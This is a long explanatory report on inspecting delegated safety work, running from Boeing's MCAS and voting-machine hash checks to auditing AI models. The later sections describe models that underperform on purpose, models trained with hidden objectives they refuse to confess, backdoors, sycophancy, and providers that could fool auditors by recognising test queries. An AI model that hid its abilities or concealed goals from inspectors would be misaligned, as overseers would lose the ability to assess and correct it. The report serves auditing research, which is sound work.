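Boeing assumed that a pilot would respond correctly within four seconds. At 0.27 degrees a second, MCAS would have moved the stabiliser only about 1.1 degrees by then. The panel found no study supporting the four-second figure, which came from guidance for test pilots who know what is about to fail. A NASA study of airline pilots had measured much longer response times. Boeing also assumed that the crew would completely undo each movement, and concluded that repeated activations were no worse than one.

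MCAS read one of the aircraft's two sensors at a time and did not compare them. The certification rules for a new version of an old aircraft partly explain how this design was certified. They cover what has changed and what the change affects, and the sensors were the same as on the previous 737. Boeing had already analysed a worse case, in which one sensor failed and the other gave a false reading, and classed it as catastrophic. It therefore did not update that analysis when it added MCAS, even though MCAS made a single false reading far more dangerous.

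Boeing had designed MCAS for high-speed turns, with a limit of 0.6 degrees per activation. During flight tests, it extended MCAS to low speeds and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees, or about nine seconds of movement. The panel could trace the change through the software requirements. Revision C had only high-speed values, Revision D added the low-speed ones, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The safety assessment covered the requirements only up to Revision C, because Boeing considered high speed the critical case.

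The safety assessment also contained a doubtful calculation. A false activation counted as "hazardous", so its probability could be no more than 1 in 10 million. Boeing met that limit partly by multiplying the system's failure probability by 1 in 1,000, the chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its range of speeds and manoeuvres. That allowed a failure rate 1,000 times higher. The panel thought the factor was meant for choosing flight tests, not for this calculation.

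Some FAA staff had heard of MCAS, but information about it was scattered among documents and disconnected groups. The certification papers did not make clear which signals MCAS used or how far it could move the stabiliser. Boeing also removed MCAS from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA group that decided on training was not fully aware of it. In a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived that group. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud the next year.

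The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure was harsher than the panel. Its *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020) blames faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report, but its main technical criticisms agree with the panel's.

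Indonesia's accident report spreads the blame more widely. It also describes poor maintenance and incomplete reporting by the crew of the previous flight, who had met the same fault, switched off the stabiliser's motor and landed safely. Ethiopia's final report concentrates on MCAS. The US National Transportation Safety Board agreed that MCAS had contributed but argued that the Ethiopian crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Even so, a design that depends on every crew reacting correctly within seconds leaves little margin for error.

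### Would reading the code have helped?

A reviewer who compared the MCAS code with its specification would probably have passed it. The tests for level A would not have exposed the danger either, since they check whether the program follows its requirements. But a reviewer asking a broader question might have noticed that the code read only one sensor, could activate repeatedly, and included a set of low-speed values added since the last safety assessment.

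The FAA could have learned all this faster from an accurate two-page description. The Joint Authorities Technical Review believed that if FAA specialists had known the details, they would probably have demanded a separate analysis, which would likely have shown that the stabiliser could overpower the pilot's other means of raising the nose. It would also have helped to put airline pilots in a simulator and have a sensor fail unexpectedly, setting off all the resulting alarms at once. Boeing had not tested the full effect of such a failure on the crew's workload.

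A related function did contain the kind of error that code review or a careful test can catch. The MAX was supposed to warn pilots when its two sensors disagreed, but the software displayed the warning only if the airline had bought an optional gauge. Boeing discovered this in 2017 but did not tell the FAA or most airlines until after the first crash. Indonesia's investigators listed the missing warning as a contributing factor in that crash.

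FAA (2021) lists the single sensor and the repeated commands as the first two safety issues the redesign had to address. MCAS now compares the readings from both sensors, activates only once for each event, and cannot push the nose down harder than the pilot can pull it up.

### The 2020 law and Boeing's powers in 2026

Congress kept delegation but changed its terms in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Manufacturers must tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without a pilot's command, and report design changes that would materially alter what they have submitted. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour for a critical design feature before it can delegate approval of that feature. The FAA also approves each employee of the manufacturer who acts on its behalf. These employees may now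 contact FAA staff directly, and managers who interfere with their work can be fined.

The law did not make those employees independent of Boeing. In 2024, an expert panel created under the law reported that Boeing had reorganised the unit and reduced the opportunities for retaliation, but that managers could still punish a reviewer through pay or the order of layoffs.

Boeing has since regained another power, that of issuing the airworthiness certificate each new aircraft needs before delivery. The FAA took over this task for the MAX in 2019, and for the larger 787 in 2022 because of production faults. From September 2025 the FAA and Boeing issued the certificates in alternate weeks. The FAA found comparable production quality in both sets of weeks and returned the whole task to Boeing from 20 July 2026, according to FAA (2026). The FAA had already renewed the unit's general authority for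 three years in May 2025.

Alternating weeks was a sensible way to test a delegate, because each side's findings could be checked against the other's. But the comparison covered only how well Boeing builds aircraft. As Airways points out, the decision does not mean that Boeing is certifying the design of either aircraft again. A repeat of the MCAS mistake would be a design fault, so it would be present in every aircraft that Boeing built correctly.

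### The Airbus A320 recall

An update can also introduce a fault into software with a long safe history. On 30 October 2025 a JetBlue A320 suddenly pitched down, lost altitude and diverted to Tampa, where some passengers went to hospital. Airbus concluded that "intense solar radiation may corrupt data critical to the functioning of flight controls" (Runway Girl Network's *EASA issues Emergency AD for software fix on A320 Family aircraft*).

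The suspect part was version L104 of the elevator aileron computer, which helps control the aircraft's pitch and roll. On 28 November the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) ordered airlines to replace or modify it before the next flight, except for short flights without passengers to reach a workshop. About 6,000 aircraft were affected, according to ch-aviation's *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*. The fix for newer aircraft was essentially to undo a recent software update, which took a few hours at most, while older ones needed new hardware (ch-aviation).

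EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency order in July, still calls the computer's malfunction only a "possible contributing factor". It warns that, in the worst case, an uncommanded movement could overstress the aircraft's structure. Neither EASA nor Airbus has shown publicly which step of the approval should have caught the weakness. Coverage tests would be unlikely to catch it, because they exercise the program's logic, normally on the assumption that the memory holds what the program put there. The recall itself worked well. Within a month of one incident, the regulator had named the faulty version and a safe one to go back to.

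### Safety reports written by AI companies

AI developers also test their own products and write the reports that outsiders rely on, but with less supervision than Boeing had. Boeing's reviewers owed a legal duty to the FAA and applied published standards, while a developer's safety team normally answers only to the company, which often chooses the tests. An embedded evaluator would at least be paid by someone other than the developer.

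The outdated assessment is the Boeing failure that an AI company could most easily repeat. Suppose a developer tests a model in March, trains it further in April, lets it send emails and run programs in May, and releases it in June. A safety report based on the March tests could be accurate about the model tested and still not describe the product released. The developer should therefore state the model version and tools used in each test, and explain why any result from an earlier version still holds.

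AI developers also rely on assumptions about how people will behave. A company may judge an AI agent safe because a user must approve each risky action. But if users approve hundreds of requests a day with barely a glance, their approval offers little protection. The company would be making the same kind of mistake as Boeing, which assumed that pilots would respond to a malfunction within four seconds. The company can test the safeguard by inserting harmful requests into a trial and counting how many the users stop.

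A regulator that accepts such reports needs enough specialists of its own to decide which parts to check, and should decide after seeing a complete description of the system. The FAA let Boeing take over the review of the MCAS documents before the agency understood what MCAS could do. A regulator of AI could itself review any ability that is new, has grown since the last assessment, or lets a model act without a person's approval, and delegate routine tests whose results it can repeat. The employees who run the delegated tests should be able to call the regulator without asking their managers first.

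## Checking that the software in use is the version that was inspected

A software review applies only to the version that the reviewers examined. Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS covered older requirements than the ones the FAA certified, and American Coin's video poker machines ran chips that Nevada had never approved. To rely on an inspection, an authority has to confirm that the binary running in a casino, a polling place or a phone network was built from the source code that the reviewers read. It has to repeat that check after every update.

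### Six steps and how they fail

The usual procedure runs as follows:

1. The laboratory compiles the reviewed source code on a clean computer, or watches the maker do it. If the maker controls the computer, someone can slip in another file, as Eddie Tipton reportedly did.
2. The laboratory records a hash of each resulting file. This protects nothing if the hash is easy to forge, or if the list leaves out settings that affect how the program behaves.
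3. It stores a reference copy of the source code, the build tools and the binary. Without one, investigators may later notice a mismatch but have no way to find out what changed.
4. The maker or the owner installs the program. A technician may load the wrong version or add a file afterwards.
5. Inspectors compare hashes on machines in use. They may check too few machines, warn the owner first, or use a faulty checking tool.
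6. The authority approves changes before anyone installs them. Makers may skip this step for an urgent repair, especially if approval takes months.

### Slot machines that hash their own files

To check a slot machine, an inspector traditionally switches it off, takes out the chip or disk that holds the program, and hashes it on a separate device. The casino loses income while the machine is off, and the handling can damage the part. *Empowering Regulators with GAT* (Toms, 2023), a white paper from the testing laboratory GLI, describes a faster method. The inspector connects a laptop to the machine by cable and instructs the machine to hash its own files. While it does so, the inspector starts the check on the next one, and later compares the results with the hashes that GLI recorded at certification.

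A rigged machine could still report the right hashes. Toms responds that the laboratory tested the hashing program along with everything else, and that inspectors verified the software before anyone installed it. Those checks don't show whether somebody altered the machine after it arrived, which is the main reason for checking machines on the casino floor. Toms's other advice is sounder. He recommends the method as a complement to outside checks, and notes that it does not count as verification by a third party.

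The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and Associated Equipment* (2026) also require machines to support a keyed hash, whose result depends on both a key and the files. If the inspector picks a new key for each check, a rigged machine cannot store the correct result in advance. It could still keep a copy of the approved files and hash those while running others. Inspectors can avoid this problem by reading the storage with outside equipment.

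Nevada's standards also require routine checks. A machine must verify its programs whenever someone switches it on, resets it or opens its door, and must not run any that fail. Servers that deliver games to many machines must check themselves at least every 24 hours and keep the results for 90 days. Getting administrator access to such a server requires at least two people, so a dishonest insider would need an accomplice.

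An inspector's own equipment can also compromise the software it checks. Ron Harris, the Nevada official who rigged slot machines, put his cheating program into the laptops that field agents used to check them, according to the Las Vegas Sun's *Slot cheater receives seven year prison term*. When an agent connected a laptop to a machine, the laptop installed the program. Checking equipment should be able to read a machine's files but not write to them, and someone other than the person who programmed the equipment should examine it.

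A program that matches the inspected version may have since lost its approval. Casinos can look up a program's status with the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Hash Verifier*, whose database the Board tries to update weekly. A program that lost its approval yesterday might still appear as approved.

### Uncertified software in 17 California counties

In 2003 California learned that Diebold had installed uncertified software in Alameda County's voting systems, and state auditors then checked every county that used the company's equipment. Kim Alexander, a campaigner for verifiable elections, attended the meeting where the auditors presented their first results. Alexander (2003) wrote in *Report on the use of uncertified software in California voting machines* that all 17 counties had some software or firmware that the state had not certified. The newest certified version of the program on the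 counties' central computers was 117.17, but auditors found five later versions. Los Angeles, Trinity and Lassen counties also had versions without federal approval.

On 30 April 2004 the California Secretary of State, Kevin Shelley, banned a newer Diebold touch-screen model in four counties. He also withdrew approval of touch-screen systems in 10 other counties until they added security measures. Shelley said Diebold had misled his staff by claiming that the newer model was close to federal approval, and he asked the state's attorney general to investigate, according to the Los Angeles Times' *State Blocks Digital Voting*. Diebold had apologised the week before for the unapproved software in Alameda County.

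GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported in 2005 that Indiana officials, like California's, had caught a vendor installing uncertified software. Neither case is evidence that anyone changed votes, and some of the new versions may well have fixed errors. But the state's certificates described software that the counties were not using, and nobody noticed until officials compared version numbers, which is much simpler than reading code.

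### Hash checks on voting machines today

Federal certification now starts the chain with a "trusted build". The testing laboratory compiles the source code it has examined, installs the result on the voting equipment and records a hash of each file. The EAC, the agency that certifies voting systems, says the purpose is to show that the examined code produced the program and that nobody added anything to it. The laboratory then sends the hashes to the EAC, which sends them to the state, which sends them to the counties, according to the Texas Secretary of State's *Mastering Hash Validation*.

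The EAC also sends staff to compare the software on voting machines in use with the certified version, but only where local officials volunteer. EAC staff checked a ClearVote system on 1 July 2025, according to the EAC's *Benton County, Washington Hash Verification Project* (2026), and an ES&S system on 29 and 30 September, according to its *Cochise County, Arizona Hash Verification Project* (2026).

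Counties still depend on vendors for part of the check. The Texas Secretary of State tells local officials that the vendor provides the instructions for producing a hash, and the vendor may also provide the comparison tool. Zero Day's *Voting's Hash Problem* quotes the objection that the check can no longer "keep the vendor honest" if the vendor carries it out.

In 2020 Brian Mechler, an examiner working for Texas, tested a hash-checking tool that ES&S supplied with one of its voting systems (Mechler 2020, *Voting System Examination of Election Systems & Software EVS 6.1.1.0*). Princeton CITP's *Voting Machine Hashcode Testing* explains that the tool reported no problem when the reference hash was missing. Federal certification had not caught the error, probably because testers had used the tool only as its makers intended. Officials can test any such tool in a few minutes by checking that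 it rejects both an altered file and an empty reference list.

### How many machines to check

Suppose someone has altered 10 of 1,000 identical machines, and inspectors check 50 at random. The first altered machine has 950 chances in 1,000 of being outside the sample. If it is, the second has 949 in 999, and so on for all ten. The chance that the inspectors miss every one is therefore:

(950 ÷ 1,000) × (949 ÷ 999) × … × (941 ÷ 991) ≈ 0.60

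They have about a 40% chance of finding at least one. For a 95% chance, they would have to check about 260. If only one machine had been altered, they would have to check 950 for the same chance.

Inspectors can spread this work over several months. If they draw a new random sample of 50 every month, their chance of finding an altered machine passes 95% after six months, provided nobody changes the machines back. The inspectors must choose the machines themselves and give no warning.

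Texas asks counties to check at least one unit of each device type and version (Texas Secretary of State, *Logic and Accuracy Testing*, 2023). In the example above, checking one machine would have only a 1% chance of finding the tampering, but it would be enough if a vendor had installed the wrong version on every machine. A county worried about both problems needs to check a random sample as well as one unit of each type.

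### Huawei's code and British phone networks

A hash check compares an installed binary with a reference binary. It gives no assurance about the source code unless someone has shown that the reference binary was built from the code that reviewers read, a property called binary equivalence. British officials spent years trying to establish this for equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei.

In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, where security-cleared staff examine the code of products used in British phone networks. Huawei owns and funds the centre. An oversight board led by the government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has reported on its work, and its conclusions changed over time:

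- In 2016 the board was satisfied that the centre was giving the government the assurance it needed (the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2016* (2016)).
- In 2018 it reported that the NCSC wanted every product to have repeatable builds, so that the centre could "routinely show equivalence" between installed binaries and its source code. It also criticised Huawei's control of software from other companies (Capacity Media's *UK security report identifies Huawei shortcomings in network systems*).
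- In 2019 it found no material progress and could give only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks. Li and Soo, writing in the South China Morning Post, noted that the board did not blame the defects on interference by the Chinese state.
- In 2020 it again gave only limited assurance.
- In 2021 it reported considerable progress on several known problems, and progress on binary equivalence that met expectations. But it saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's software during 2020 (HCSEC Oversight Board (2021)).

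The centre had therefore been reading source code for more than seven years before the board could expect it to routinely check that the code matched the equipment in use. That work was still useful, because errors in the code were probably in the installed products too. But if Huawei had wanted to hide something, it could have given the centre clean code and shipped a different binary.

The *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* traced much of the difficulty to how Huawei built its software. Some of the company's tools were so old that their makers no longer supported them, and some did not produce the same output every time. Reviewers of a 4G base station found 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. An engineer who repaired a flaw in one copy could easily miss the others.

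The 2021 findings also show that code can be bad even when binary equivalence confirms that reviewers read the right code. In July 2020 the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei equipment from their 5G networks by the end of 2027, mainly because new American sanctions would force Huawei to use chips that British experts would find harder to vet.

### Reproducible builds and compromised compilers

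The remedy for Huawei's problem is a reproducible build, which turns the same source code into an identical binary every time. Ordinary builds often don't, because the compiler may insert the date or the name of a folder, or process files in whatever order the computer lists them. Engineers can fix this by setting a standard date, sorting the files and recording the exact version of every tool. A second team can then compile the code on its own computer and check that the hash of its binary matches the original's. In test builds of Debian, a free operating system with tens of thousands of packages, well over 90% of the packages come out identical.

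A second build could have exposed an attack on the American company SolarWinds. In 2020, attackers whom the US government linked to Russian intelligence had malware on the computers that compiled the company's network software. The malware swapped one source file just as compilation began, then restored the original. About 18,000 customers received the altered program with SolarWinds' genuine digital signature on it. Anyone reading the stored source code would have found nothing wrong, but a reproducible build on an uninfected computer would have produced a different hash from that of the released program.

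Both builds would contain the same hidden code if both teams used the same compromised compiler. Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how this could happen in a 1984 lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. An attacker alters a compiler so that it adds a secret password whenever it compiles the login program. The attacker also adds code that copies both alterations into any new version of the compiler that it compiles. The attacker can then delete the alterations from the source code, and every new version compiled with the altered compiler will still contain them.

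David A. Wheeler, a computer scientist, devised a test for this called diverse double-compiling. The tester compiles the suspect compiler's source code with an unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler has not been tampered with and the builds are reproducible, the final binary is identical to the suspect one. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to plant matching malicious code in both compilers. Most regulators will never need to do this for a slot machine, but a laboratory should at least get its compiler from someone other than the company it is inspecting.

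### A model behind a network connection

Hashing a 200-gigabyte file of AI model weights takes only a few minutes, and any further training changes the hash. But while an inspector can examine a slot machine in person, users of most commercial models send text to a data centre and get text back, so they cannot see which file the server has loaded.

A model's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot, Grok, began raising claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation. Changing a filter can affect behaviour just as suddenly. A provider may also save memory by storing each weight less precisely, for example in 4 bits instead of 16, and the rounded model will sometimes answer differently.

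Many services also route requests among several models or groups of servers. In September 2025 Anthropic published an account of three faults that had made its Claude models worse for several weeks. Checking a hash of the weights would not have detected them. One fault sent some requests to servers set up for a different purpose, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to one model. Another came from a compiler and sometimes made the system drop the most likely next word.

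Comparing answers exactly is also difficult. In 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines sent an open model the same question 1,000 times, with the randomness setting at zero, and got 80 different answers. Computers round numbers slightly differently depending on how many requests they process together, and a tiny difference can change which word comes next. The company's engineers rewrote the calculations to remove this effect, and all 1,000 answers were then identical. In a speed test with a smaller model, the rewritten version took about 60% longer. Such calculations are the nearest thing AI models have to a reproducible build. Rebuilding the weights from the training data would mean paying to train the model again.

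### Testing for a substitute from the outside

A provider can save money by answering with a cheaper model than the one it advertises. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) treats detecting this as a comparison of two probability distributions. For a given prompt x, the advertised model would give each possible answer y with probability P(spec)(y | x), and the service gives it with probability P(actual)(y | x). The auditor has to decide from a limited number of answers whether the two distributions are the same. A good test rarely flags an honest provider, rarely misses a substituted model, and still works if the provider tries to defeat it.

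The simplest tests send the same prompts to the service and to a reference copy of the model, and compare how often each answer appears. In 2024, researchers at Stanford ran such a test on 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models and found that 11 had a different distribution of answers from Meta's original weights. Running a model at lower numerical precision could also cause a difference, so a difference does not prove fraud.

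Finding a provider that cheats only some of the time is harder. If it uses the substitute for a fraction ρ of requests, then:

P(actual) = (1 − ρ) × P(spec) + ρ × P(alt)

P(alt) describes the substitute's answers. When ρ is 10%, only about 20 of 200 answers come from the substitute, and no single answer reveals the substitution. Honest providers also choose different settings, such as the amount of randomness, a penalty for repeated words or a default system prompt, and these can shift the answers more than an occasional substitute does.

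*API-TAIL* (2026) tests for a substitute model by measuring how surprising each answer would be if it came from the advertised model. Legitimate settings shift the whole batch of answers together, while a substitute produces some answers that remain unusual however much randomness the auditor assumes. The researchers collected 143,955 responses from 26 honest services and six substitute models. When they adjusted competing tests to tolerate the same legitimate settings, those tests had no power to detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests.

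To measure surprise, the auditor must be able to run the advertised model. That was possible here because anyone can download the two models involved, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. For a closed model, a regulator would need access to a reference copy. False alarms also matter, since a test that flags 1% of honest providers would wrongly flag about ten in a survey of 1,000. A provider might also recognise the auditor's questions and use the real model only for those, as Volkswagen's cars did with emissions tests. The questions should therefore look like ordinary traffic and come from ordinary accounts.

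### Hardware attestation and cryptographic proofs

Hardware attestation gives the auditor direct evidence of what a server is running. As the server starts, a protected part of its processor hashes the software being loaded, then signs the hashes with a secret key that the processor's manufacturer can vouch for. A remote auditor checks the signature and compares the hashes with those from the inspection. The approved software must also check the hashes of the weights and the system prompt before it answers any queries. Unlike a spot check, attestation can cover every server. Apple has used it since 2024 for the servers that handle some of its AI features. An iPhone sends data to one of these servers only if attestation shows that the server is running software on a public list.

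Attestation takes little computing power. Marcin Chrapek and colleagues found in 2025 that running language models in the protected mode of Nvidia's H100 chip reduced the amount of text they could process by 4% to 8%. The main weakness of attestation is that someone with physical access to the server can forge it. In October 2025 researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which uses equipment costing less than $1,000 to read signals between a processor and its memory. They extracted keys from protected Intel and AMD processors and could forge attestations. The provider under suspicion owns the server, so a regulator that relies on attestation still needs some control over the building, such as seals, cameras or surprise visits.

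Zero-knowledge proofs do not depend on trusting the hardware. The provider publishes a hash-like commitment to the model's weights, then supplies a proof that those weights produced a given answer. Producing the proof is slow. In 2025 a system called zkGPT needed just under 25 seconds to prove one calculation by GPT-2, a 2019 model whose smallest version has about 124 million weights. If the time grew in proportion to the number of weights, a model with 100 billion weights would need more than five hours.

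Auditors who can run the model themselves can use a less demanding method called TOPLOC, which the company Prime Intellect published in 2025. The provider stores a short fingerprint of the model's internal activity with each answer, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens (words or parts of words). The auditor later runs some of the answers through the reference copy and compares fingerprints. In the company's experiments, this method detected every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm.

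Random checks work well because each one is nearly conclusive. If a provider uses a substitute for 10% of its answers, an auditor who checks 50 at random has a 99.5% chance of catching at least one substituted answer. But a provider could generate an answer with the substitute and then run that answer through the real model to get a valid fingerprint. The auditor should also check that the real model would plausibly have produced those words. *API-TAIL* measures something close to this.

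### Which changes need a new inspection

All these methods can show that something has changed, but the regulator must decide whether the change matters. Gambling regulators differ on which changes matter. Nevada exempts most graphics from approval, while the Virginia Administrative Code's *Slot machines* counts a change to a graphics program as a modification if it affects play or the operation of the equipment. For voting systems, the EAC approves minor changes that don't alter a system's functions. One such change in January 2026 corrected clerical errors in a list of Hart's third-party software.

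AI developers find it much harder to predict what a change will affect. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, and the new version flattered users and endorsed bad ideas. It had done well in the company's standard tests and in a trial with users, although some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI withdrew it within days. A workable rule would sort changes by how much they could affect, whatever the developer expects:

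| Change | Reason for concern | Suitable response |
|---|---|---|
| Further training of the weights | Can alter any behaviour | New inspection of the main risks, and a quick comparison for the rest |
| New tools or permissions, or longer work without supervision | The same mistake can do more damage | New inspection of what the model can do with them |
| System prompt or filters | Can alter behaviour within minutes | Notice to the regulator and a fixed set of tests, with a new inspection if the results shift or a safeguard disappears |
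| Numerical precision, chips or compiler | Usually small effects, occasionally large ones | Comparison with the reference copy on the same inputs |
| Another model added to the routing | Some users get a model that nobody has inspected | Inspection before it receives any requests |
| Billing, page design or documentation | Little or none | An entry in the change log |

A developer should not decide alone which row applies. In Nevada, the chair of the Gaming Control Board decides whether a modified machine differs enough to count as a new one, according to the Nevada Gaming Commission. A maker who learns that an approved machine no longer meets the standards must tell the Board within three business days. If the chair revokes an approval, the revocation stays in force while the maker contests it. Each comparison should also be made against the version that inspectors last examined, as the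 FDA requires for medical devices that makers retrain.

The provider also needs to record which weights, prompt, filters and precision produced each answer. It can store a short hash of the whole list with the answer, which takes almost no space. It must also keep the components themselves, as the CFTC wanted trading firms to do with their old code.

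## Planning an inspection of an AI model

Suppose a developer called Alder wants to release Tern 2, a model that can write and run programs for hours without supervision. Alder tests its models on cyberattack tasks, such as retrieving a password hidden on a poorly protected computer, and its safety plan requires stronger safeguards for any model that solves at least half of them. Alder reports that Tern 2 solved 31%, compared with 34% for Tern 1. The drop is odd because Tern 2 is much better than Tern 1 at ordinary programming. A regulator with the power to inspect the model has to decide whether to believe the result. The regulator can take some of the numbers for its inspection plan from published audits but has to guess the others.

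### Choosing the question

The regulator could ask whether Tern 2 can solve at least half of the tasks when it uses its full ability. That question has a numerical answer, which determines whether Alder must add safeguards. "Is Tern 2 safe?" is too broad for any team to answer. "Is Tern 2 hiding its skill on purpose?" is narrower, but the cause may be impossible to establish. It still matters, because a model that hides one ability may hide others, so the regulator keeps it as a secondary question with less time.

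The researchers who investigated at OpenAI's offices worked from seven questions agreed in advance. A fixed list keeps an inspection short and lets the developer prepare the right material, but it can prevent the team from following up a surprise. The regulator therefore keeps a fifth of the time free for unplanned leads, though that fraction is a guess. A question does not belong on the list if nobody can say beforehand which result would change the decision.

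### What examining the weights can now show

In 2025 Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a hidden objective into a model and had teams search for it. According to Goyal and colleagues, a team with the weights and the training data found it, while a team that could only send queries did not. The training data may have helped the successful team more than the weights did. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the successful tools in the company's earlier experiments worked by helping the auditor trace odd behaviour back to the training data. These tools would be much less useful if the relevant data were very rare.

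Anthropic's newer method is meant to read the objective from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. It uses two altered copies of the model. One is trained to turn the activations at a given word into a short description, and the other is trained to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. Training minimizes the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original activations and ĥ is the reconstruction. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) reports that the reconstructions captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the activations.

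They tested the method on the model from the 2025 exercise, whose hidden motive leads to dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An AI agent given the descriptions, but not the training data, identified the motive in 12% to 15% of its attempts. Without the descriptions, it succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other tools for reading activations. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be 72% to 80%. In practice, the attempts would probably tend to miss the same things, and an investigator who didn't know the answer would still have to recognise it among ten candidates.

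The method has also helped find the cause of a real fault. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The descriptions suggested that the model had wrongly inferred that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples in which the questions had been translated into English but the answers had not.

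However, the descriptions sometimes mention things that are not in the conversation. A reader can catch those mistakes by checking the conversation, but a false description of the model's reasoning is much harder to catch. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that researchers know the true hidden objective only when they planted it themselves, which is never the case for a commercial model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found a partial check. When they rewrote tests to look more realistic, the descriptions less often mentioned that the model was being tested, as expected if the method works. Tern 2's inspectors can use such descriptions as leads, but should confirm each one by another method.

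### Where simpler methods did as well

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) compared auditing methods on 56 models. Each model had one of 14 planted behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and had been trained not to confess it. An AI investigator chatted with each model, used one extra tool at a time, and then made ten guesses at the behaviour. An attempt succeeded if any guess was right.

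| Extra tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None, only ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a second AI model writing many varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Writing the start of the model's answer for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Altering activations to push the model toward honesty | 22.3% |

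The three best tools needed no access to the model's internals. Without the second model's prompts, they did no better than ordinary chat, so most of their benefit came from the variety of prompts. White-box tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on some of the easier models, but hardly changed it on models that had learned their behaviour from example conversations. The best tools lost most of their advantage on the hardest models. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that sometimes overlooked evidence a tool had found, so skilled people might get better results with the same tools.

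*Pando* (2026) found that questioning models predicted their behaviour at least as well as any white-box method when the models explained their decisions faithfully. When the explanations were missing or misleading, the best white-box methods improved accuracy by 3 to 5 percentage points, but several others helped little.

The case for white-box access is stronger when inspectors are looking for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only in response to a trigger that a tester is unlikely to type by chance. *AI Integrity* (2026) argues that white-box methods can often detect backdoors that black-box tests miss, but acknowledges that both approaches have serious weaknesses.

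### The UK exercises on deliberate underperformance

The UK AI Security Institute has run the exercises closest to the question about Tern 2. In those described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), one team trained five models and a second team had to work out which were underperforming on purpose. Each team had three or four people. The underperforming models did badly on certain tests unless the prompt contained a password. Their results with the password proved that they could do better. The first team could also give any of its models, even the honest ones, distracting habits such as overusing double negatives.

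In a practice round of 40 person-hours, simple methods mostly worked, although the testers missed one underperforming model. The main exercise used harder models. The testers spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations, but classified only one of the five models correctly. They missed an underperforming model and wrongly judged all three honest ones to be underperforming. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they caught the one they had missed but still misjudged three of the five.

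Reading transcripts failed largely because the first team had trained its models to imitate a weaker model's answers. Detectors that looked for signs of deception in the models' activations did better, but double negatives caused false alarms.

Further training worked best. Training on one correct worked example from a test restored the full ability of every underperforming model. Honest models sometimes improved too, so improvement did not prove concealment. Training on examples from tests where the model was not underperforming did not work.

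These results are a good reason to focus mainly on what Tern 2 can do, because training can reveal a model's abilities even when it fails to prove concealment. Taylor and colleagues warn that a model locked with a password may be easier to unlock than one that underperforms for reasons of its own. They also could not calculate a detection rate, because they had too few models and only one team of testers.

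### How much access to request

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) proposes three levels of access and matches them to standards in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models. The code calls for "appropriate" access but does not explain what that means.

| Level | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might be enough | Standard in the EU code |
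|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model with low risk | "Best practice" |
| AL2 | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in ability | "The state of the art" |
| AL3 | White-box, including further training | Comprehensive | A step-change in ability, or a release that depends on the result | "More innovative" processes |

Tern 2 belongs at AL3, because the most useful test involves training the model further and the result will decide which safeguards the model needs. An inspection at a lower level would be quicker to arrange and expose fewer secrets, but the UK exercise suggests that it could easily miss concealed ability.

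AL3 does not have to mean a copy of the weights. The regulator asks for these things:

- a version of Tern 2 without filters or training to refuse requests
- the ability to start the model's answers and have it continue raw text, which an ordinary customer may not be able to do
- the probabilities of possible next words, and activations from one layer near the output
- short rounds of further training on examples the inspectors choose
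- searches of the training data, run on Alder's computers
- interviews with the engineers who trained and tested the model.

The request for one layer comes from Goyal and colleagues, who measured how far an auditor can replace one resource with another. The resources were the level of access, the number of queries and the size of the auditor's detection program. An auditor can substitute one set of resources for another if the best audit score achieved with each is the same. In their lie-detection test, adding layers beyond the one nearest the output improved the score only slightly, as did using a detection program 25 times larger.

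The trade-off between queries and internal access differed between models, however. Using only the reply text, the detector scored 0.78 on one model and 0.91 on another, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. On the first model, more queries could make up for the missing internal access. More access made the detector worse at catching some kinds of lie it had not been trained on. The regulator should therefore start with access to one layer and reserve the right to ask for more.

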